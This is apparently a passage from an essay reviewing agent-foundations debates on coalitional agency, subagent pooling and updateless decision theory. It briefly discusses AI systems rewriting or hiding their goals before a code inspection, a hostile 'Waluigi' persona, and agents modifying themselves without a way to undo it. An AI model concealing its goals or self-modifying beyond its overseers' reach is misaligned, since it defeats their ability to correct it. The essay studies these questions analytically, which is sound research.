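Wyeth suggested that an agent that is truly a coalition might look like Nash bargaining between subagents. He predicted that it would be unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that this is "very far from the Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

With the cakes, it depends on the shape of the utilities. If they are linear, a random leader takes all ten cakes and each person expects 5, exactly as with an even split, so Wyeth is right that the collapse costs nothing on average. If the utility of x cakes is √x, each further cake is worth less than the last:

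random leader: ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58 each

even split: √5 ≈ 2.24 each

With curved utilities such as these square roots, the random leader is wasteful, as Ngo says, but his complaint about weighted sums no longer applies. With equal weights, √x + √(10 − x) is largest at five cakes each, so an ordinary maximiser would also divide them evenly. With linear utilities, the weighted sum looks bad but the random leader is harmless. In both cases, outcomes alone give Alice and Bob no reason to remain a coalition.

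A commenter on Ngo's essay made the general version of this objection. Two rational agents that merge will want to reach the Pareto frontier, since otherwise a different merger would be better for both. To get there, they must become a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, occasionally tossing a coin to decide which sum. Another commenter pointed out that even the indifferent agent in the cake example can be useful to both people. It can give the cakes to whoever is cheaper to supply on the day, so that over many possible days each person can expect more than an even split would bring.

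Ngo agreed with the second commenter's points but thought they held only under idealised conditions, and he answered both commenters by raising the problem of trust. Alice could run everything while giving Bob's interests their full weight, but once she had the power she would have little reason to continue. Bob would rather keep control of some decisions, even if the pair then sometimes act inconsistently. Under a weighted sum, each of them can also gain by lying about what they want. "I cut, you choose" works without honesty, because whoever cuts the cake does best by cutting it evenly.

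One reader proposed that two AI systems could build trust by jointly supervising the replacement of one of them with a new system whose source code both had inspected. Ngo thought this might work if the code contained an explicit utility function, but not for a neural network that nobody can interpret. An agent could also rewrite its goals before the inspection to gain a better bargaining position. The reader replied that a very intelligent AI could probably work out the other's original goals from its history. Ngo doubted this because the other AI would be equally good at hiding them.

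Ngo's best argument is about trust, but it also applies to his own scheme. For votes on values, he favours a random ballot, which draws one vote at random and enacts it. This is a random leader again, except that voters can agree on a compromise beforehand. With square-root utilities, Alice and Bob each have an expected utility of 1.58 if both vote for themselves and 2.24 if both vote for an even split. But if Bob keeps the agreement and Alice secretly votes for herself, her expected utility rises to 2.70 and his falls to 1.12. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so the compromise depends on a binding agreement.

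Ngo had raised this problem himself in *Coalitional agency*, where he asked what could make agreements between subagents binding when no outsider enforces them. He suggested that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments gives its future self no reason to keep the commitments it makes now. This reasoning might apply to a person over time, but he called the whole account speculative.

### Evidence from machine learning

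Wyeth also argued that the best machine-learning systems don't look like coalitions. As an example, Wyeth said that mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and use only a few at a time, didn't seem worthwhile.

That was already doubtful in March 2025, and developers have since made the opposite choice. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). In most of its layers, a small routing network picks 8 of 256 experts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, both from the summer of 2025, use the same general design. Companies chose it because it lets them run a very large model at the cost of a much smaller one.

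This doesn't make the models coalitions. For each token, the router scores the experts and sends the token to those with the highest scores. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, mainly to reduce a single measure of error. An expert has no aim of its own, makes no offers and can't refuse a token. The experts are more like the parts of the man o' war than parties to a negotiation. Wyeth was wrong about the cost, but correcting that mistake doesn't support Ngo's view.

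Finding parts of a trained network that pursue different goals and trade with one another would be better evidence. Ngo plans to work out the mathematics of such trades, look for the same patterns inside neural networks, and use the results to predict behaviour and detect lies. One reader expected today's networks to be too messy for the search to find much.

### The mathematics so far

Ngo had told Wyeth that coalitional agency needed far more mathematical structure to count as a theory. Six months after the conference, Ngo co-wrote a paper that began to supply that structure, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025). It represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution stands for both what the subagent expects and what it favours. The subagent's utility for an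 outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, which matches how developers train language models.

The subagents can combine in two ways. Linear pooling averages their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, after raising each to the power of its subagent's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Suppose there are three possible outcomes: a compromise, subagent 1's pet project and subagent 2's pet project. Subagent 1 gives them probabilities of 70%, 29.9% and 0.1%, and subagent 2 gives them 70%, 0.1% and 29.9%. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling raises the compromise to about 95%, because each subagent nearly rules out the other's project. Each subagent's expected utility, measured by its own utilities, rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Linear pooling leaves the compromise at 70% and gives each project 15%, which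 lowers each subagent's expected utility to −1.47.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others. They explain that linear pooling amounts to picking a dictator at random, which is also how collapse comes about in Wyeth's work. Logarithmic pooling can make every member better off, but only when there are three or more possible outcomes, and for some groups no choice of weights achieves this.

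Two of the theorems pose a problem for a scale-free theory. A subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, so harmony at one level doesn't guarantee harmony at the level below. Any agent in the model can also be split into any number of distinct subagents. The same would be true of a chess engine if its moves were written as probabilities, none of them zero, so being able to describe something as a coalition proves very little.

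The paper also addresses the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make a hostile persona easier to bring out. Ngo had named this as something a successful theory should explain. In the paper's model, if the friendly component is strengthened while overall behaviour stays almost unchanged, something has to offset it. If the other friendly components keep their weights, a hostile one has to grow. Much of this follows from the assumption that behaviour barely changes. Lee and colleagues present the result as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such personas in any particular language model.

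### Two changes of mind

Wyeth later added an update to the exchange, saying he had become "increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence". He credited conversations with Ngo and Abram Demski, and a thesis by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg. His main reason was that he now doubted that an embedded agent in our universe ever satisfies realizability, the condition that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Limits on computing time also seemed to rule out a mixture of hypotheses that covers everything, as AIXI's does. Wyeth now saw Bayesian learning as one of several principled ways to combine the advice of experts. He saw advantages in methods that let an expert advise on only some questions, with logical induction as an extreme case. He still endorsed the Bayesian approach when a reasonable set of hypotheses does contain the truth.

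None of this persuaded Wyeth that coalitional agency was the right direction. Experts who disagree about facts don't need separate goals, and a system can weigh their advice without bargaining. Wyeth's later work stayed close to AIXI. It includes the paper with Hutter on AIXI's failures as an embedded agent and a July 2025 post on embedded agency that *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites.

Ngo changed his mind about agent foundations as a field. He had once included it in an introductory course on AI safety as a compromise, while doubting that it was a useful line of research. In the discussion of his March essay, he said he used to think of it as the study of agents with infinite computing power, which he still considered of little relevance. He had since come to see it as the study of idealised interactions between many agents, and thought that some of its best results, such as logical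 induction, had always fit both descriptions. He also helped fund the field. Writing as ricraz in *ricraz's Shortform*, he mentioned a grant to Gietelink Oldenziel and said that his growing doubts about the value of conferences applied less to those on agent foundations.

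## Should an agent stay bound by its earlier beliefs?

Wyeth's other piece from the conference, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (March 2025), is also about how far Bayesian ideas can be pushed. It criticises updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best by its prior, even after learning more. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it might meet. Wyeth called himself a bit of an outsider to the theory, but he had just spent a week talking to people who work on it.

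### One coin toss, three theories

The usual test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. A predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it works out whether the agent would have paid on tails, and hands over $10,000 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows the rules. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

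½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, the agent knows it won't get the $10,000, and paying just loses $100.

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act that will cause the best results. One following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act whose performance would be the best news about outcomes. After tails, both agents refuse to pay, because paying causes a loss and evidence that an agent is the paying type is worthless once the prize is gone. An agent following UDT pays, because paying was the better policy before the toss.

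CDT and EDT disagree if the agent has to choose before it sees the coin but after the predictor has made its prediction. The choice can't change a prediction that already exists, so a CDT agent counts only the risk of losing $100 and refuses. An EDT agent agrees to pay, because agreeing is excellent evidence that the predictor foresaw it. (If the prediction still lies ahead, CDT also favours committing to pay.)

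An agent that follows CDT or EDT can therefore want to commit itself in advance, since it knows it will otherwise refuse later. Wei Dai's UDT, also from 2009, is meant to make this unnecessary by having the agent act as though it had already made any commitments it would have wanted to make.

### Wyeth's argument

Wyeth begins with the consistency argument for Bayesian belief, which he largely accepts. Someone who is 60% sure of rain and 60% sure of no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to get back $1. Bayes' rule extends this consistency over time by tying new beliefs to old ones and the evidence.

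But consistent beliefs can be false, and Wyeth says that a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistakes. Normally, evidence corrects them. He expects agents with different reasonable priors to reach agreement in practice, though an agent with bad enough beliefs may act in ways that keep it from ever discovering that they are wrong. An updateless agent loses the protection that evidence provides, because it can discover that its prior was wrong and still have to act on it.

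The harm this does depends on how far back the agent's commitments go, and Wyeth found that UDT researchers disagree about that. On the strongest view, the agent should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, in case someone examined its code when deciding whether to create it. It would have to make those commitments knowing nothing about the universe beyond what pure reason can establish. Wyeth finds it more sensible to start from the agent's creation or shortly afterwards. He then asks why the agent shouldn't simply make its commitments at that time, and answers that it couldn't think through them all so quickly. He suspects that UDT is really about limited computing power.

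An agent with limited computing power is uncertain about mathematics as well as facts, and Dai's theory binds it to its early beliefs about both. Wyeth thinks this makes the problem much worse, because one early mathematical error could commit the agent to a stupid strategy forever. He writes that he "just would not build a robot that way."

### A bad prior at work

Suppose an agent's prior gives 98% to the ordinary world and 2% to a strange one. In the ordinary world, someone asks for $100 every week and offers nothing in return. In the strange world, a predictor pays $10,000 a week if the agent would hand over the $100 in the ordinary world. By the prior, each week's payment is worth

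0.02 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 100 = +$102

so the updateless agent pays. It keeps paying even if the strange world is impossible and it has seen conclusive evidence of this, because the evidence doesn't change the prior. After 100 weeks it has lost $10,000, while by its prior the policy has been worth $10,200. An agent using CDT or EDT would stop as soon as it knew which world it was in.

The break-even probability p of the strange world satisfies p × 10,000 = (1 − p) × 100, which gives p = 1/101, or about 1%. The agent's prior for the strange world is only about one percentage point above that, but this is enough to make paying look better than refusing. If the strange world offered $1 million a week, a probability of about 0.01% would be enough to keep the agent paying.

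### When an updateless agent still learns

Supporters of UDT can fairly object that their agent learns in most situations. A policy can prescribe different acts after different observations, so an updateless agent that sees rain can take an umbrella. It behaves differently from an updating agent only when what it does in one possible world affects what it receives in another.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. With the payoffs used above, paying is worthwhile as long as the chance of tails is below 100/101. If 100 practice tosses all land tails, the estimated chance of tails on the next toss rises to 101/102. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, UDT takes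 them into account and refuses to pay. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT pays regardless of the practice tosses.

Wyeth's claim that UDT removes the usual repair is true only when the prior contains links between worlds. Demski agrees that this is still a serious problem, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

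### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a prior that gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward any agent whose policy follows an updating decision theory. An updateless agent with this prior will refuse counterfactual muggings even on Earth, because it still gives weight to the reward it would get in Lizard World. With the wrong prior, UDT therefore fails on counterfactual mugging, the problem that made it attractive.

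Demski also imagines a predictor that returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. The prior still assigns heads a probability of one half, so if paying was right the first time, it is right every time. He suspects that by the hundredth week many readers would feel foolish for giving up so much money for the sake of a world that never existed, and would feel even worse if the predictor had used a digit of π instead of a coin.

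As a remedy, he suggests a condition he calls Eventual Learning. The agent still chooses policies by a prior, but that prior gradually absorbs old evidence, so every fact is eventually included. Suppose each month's evidence halves the odds of the strange world in the $102 example. Its probability in the prior falls from 2% to 1.01% and then to 0.51%. The agent still pays at 1.01%, where paying is worth about $2, but stops at 0.51%, where paying is worth about −$49.

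Eventual Learning doesn't specify how fast an agent should learn. An agent that absorbs all its evidence at once satisfies the condition but is no longer updateless. Demski wants slower learning, so that an agent facing a series of muggings, each with a new coin, would learn to pay. He doesn't insist that Eventual Learning is a true requirement of rationality. He uses it mainly to show that applications of UDT rely on the unstated assumption that the agent has somehow learned which problem it faces.

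Demski then answers an imaginary critic who says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, since that is its most accurate description of reality. He replies that Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and can think the same of her own future beliefs. He gives the example of people building an AI that will use UDT on their behalf, who can't tell which of two priors better represents their beliefs. If one of the priors would lead to catastrophe, they would want the AI to find out which is correct and act on the answer, rather than stay bound to a 50–50 mixture. Demski thinks people are in the same position themselves, because they are still working out which prior they should use.

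This is a good reason not to commit to the first prior that comes along. But it requires a standard for calling one prior more correct than another, beyond accuracy about how coins actually land, and Demski admits he hasn't supplied one. He also discusses treating hypotheses as parties that bargain over the policy, which would limit what worlds like the lizards' can demand. But in a mugging, the agent gets nothing back in the world where it pays, so the hypothesis for that world has no reason to agree unless the deal is part of a larger one.

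### What an agent loses by learning

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on UDT, argued in a February 2024 post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, that no agent can have all the benefits of both learning and commitment. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to be aggressive, and both get their worst result if both are aggressive. A player who waits to see the other's move can always avoid a clash, but an opponent who knows this will be aggressive and win.

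An agent can therefore benefit from committing first, even before thinking carefully about its opponent, because careful thought might give it a reason to back down. If both players reason this way, they both commit to aggression and clash. An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, the agent has already updated on them, and if it doesn't, the agent might as well not have learned them.

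Soto's argument supports Wyeth's worry about agents that freeze their beliefs too early. It also makes Wyeth's preferred remedy look riskier, since an agent that keeps learning can lose to rivals that committed sooner.

### Could a better prior solve the problem?

Wyeth suggests that UDT might solve this with a prior chosen so carefully that nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart. The prior would have to give every world like the strange one a probability below its break-even point, however large the promised reward. Demski leaves open whether a prior can do this and still be rich enough to learn from. The imaginary critic in his essay calls such a prior delusional, because nothing in reality rules those worlds out.

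A commenter in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* argues that the prior has to end somewhere, and will do so long before it contains enough information to justify a permanent commitment. Another reader thought that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updating one, since it can always adopt a policy of ordinary learning if that scores higher. But the agent scores policies by its prior, and in the $102 example, paying forever scores higher than stopping once the strange world is known to be impossible.

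A more radical defence is that the other worlds are real. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists, in which case someone somewhere may benefit when the agent pays. One reader of Wyeth's post argued that this hypothesis deserves weight because a whole collection can be simpler to describe than any one member, just as a short program can run all possible programs. Wyeth replied that we would also have to specify our place in the collection, which cancels the gain in simplicity. He gave hypotheses of this kind about a 33% chance, but expected that a superintelligence could rule them out, and believed that agents caring only about our universe would outcompete the rest. The reader couldn't see how even a superintelligence would rule them out. Wyeth said the discussion was shifting his intuitions a little the other way.

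According to Wyeth, Garrabrant thinks the relation between an agent's past and present selves closely resembles the alignment problem, with one agent acting on behalf of another that knows less. A commenter suggested that the present agent decide which matters to leave to its more ignorant past self. This would let the agent in the $102 example stop paying without giving up every earlier commitment. Wyeth said the suggestion sounded like Garrabrant's formulation, but that he knew of no existing attempt at a formal theory that looked like it.

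### Wyeth's alternative

Wyeth proposes an agent that uses EDT to choose policies, judging them by everything it knows at the time. LessWrong users call this "Son of EDT", meaning whatever an EDT agent would turn itself into. If the agent hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss, it commits to paying and expects to gain $4,950, but if it first hears about it after the coin has landed tails, it refuses. Wyeth thinks it reasonable to ask an agent to do well only on problems it could anticipate.

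In the $102 example, this agent does well if, before making any commitments, it has learned enough to give the strange world less than a 1% chance. Wyeth concedes that if the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it exists, it may bind itself to paying while the probability is still 2%, and end up no better off than the updateless agent. He thinks it might do somewhat better on mathematical questions, since it can use whatever it has proved by the time it rewrites itself, and it may need a lot of mathematics to see that rewriting is worthwhile. He also says it is clearly unsafe to let a new agent modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it. That precaution is sensible, but it makes safety depend on when the designers let the agent commit.

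The other fault is that EDT does not "tile", meaning an EDT agent may want to switch to a different decision rule. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, the agent knows that it would refuse to pay after tails, so it has a reason to change itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a related failure in CDT, involving blackmailers who rely on an agent's original code. A CDT agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse their demands, because that can't change what its original code was. But an agent whose original code led it to refuse would never face the blackmail. According to the paper, EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

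Wyeth accepts that his agent might go through increasingly arcane changes and end up with a policy nobody can sum up neatly. He hopes researchers could still analyse how the agent behaves on the problems that matter, especially alignment. He thinks there may be no unified theory of rationality.

UDT has better prospects of tiling. Demski and colleagues prove that if an agent's reward depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any policy that includes self-modification can be replaced by one that produces the same outward behaviour without it, and so earns the same reward. They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

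They also prove a result for an earlier version of UDT, in which the agent chooses one response at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. If it is offered $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice and nothing for pressing one of each, it may press red both times because it expects its other choice to be red. The theorem assumes that such failures don't happen. It also assumes that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be before knowing what it will choose, like a chess player who knows the value of the next move before finding it.

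Neither theorem resolves Wyeth's objection. The agent that pays $100 a week doesn't want to change its decision rule either, because the payments remain worthwhile under its prior. Demski and colleagues themselves call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", since its early beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, but don't yet know how to make it do so.

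### From decision theory to trust

*Understanding Trust* is dated March 11, 2025, four days after the conference was due to end, but Demski had drafted it in 2024 for the first ILIAD conference. He wrote a follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, for ILIAD's 2025 conference and calls it an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This suits an embedded agent better, since almost anything a physical machine does could damage it.

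*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* continues the work on UDT by relaxing the chess-player assumption. It allows the agent to misjudge its later choices, as long as the error averages to zero as the agent learns.

Demski has meanwhile moved away from perfecting decision theory. On his mentor page for MATS, a research training programme, he describes his earlier questions as "somewhat esoteric" and says he now prioritises a model closer to what happens in leading AI companies. The model has two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents an AI's progress, and he asks when the first should trust the second. Both update on what they learn, so this model avoids the dispute over UDT.

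Demski's account doesn't connect this change to the Pittsburgh conference, and the 2024 draft shows that he was already working on trust. *Seeking Collaborators* describes the difficulty of trusting an agent without being able to work out its future actions in detail. Reflective oracles avoid this difficulty, but no real computer seems able to do what they do.
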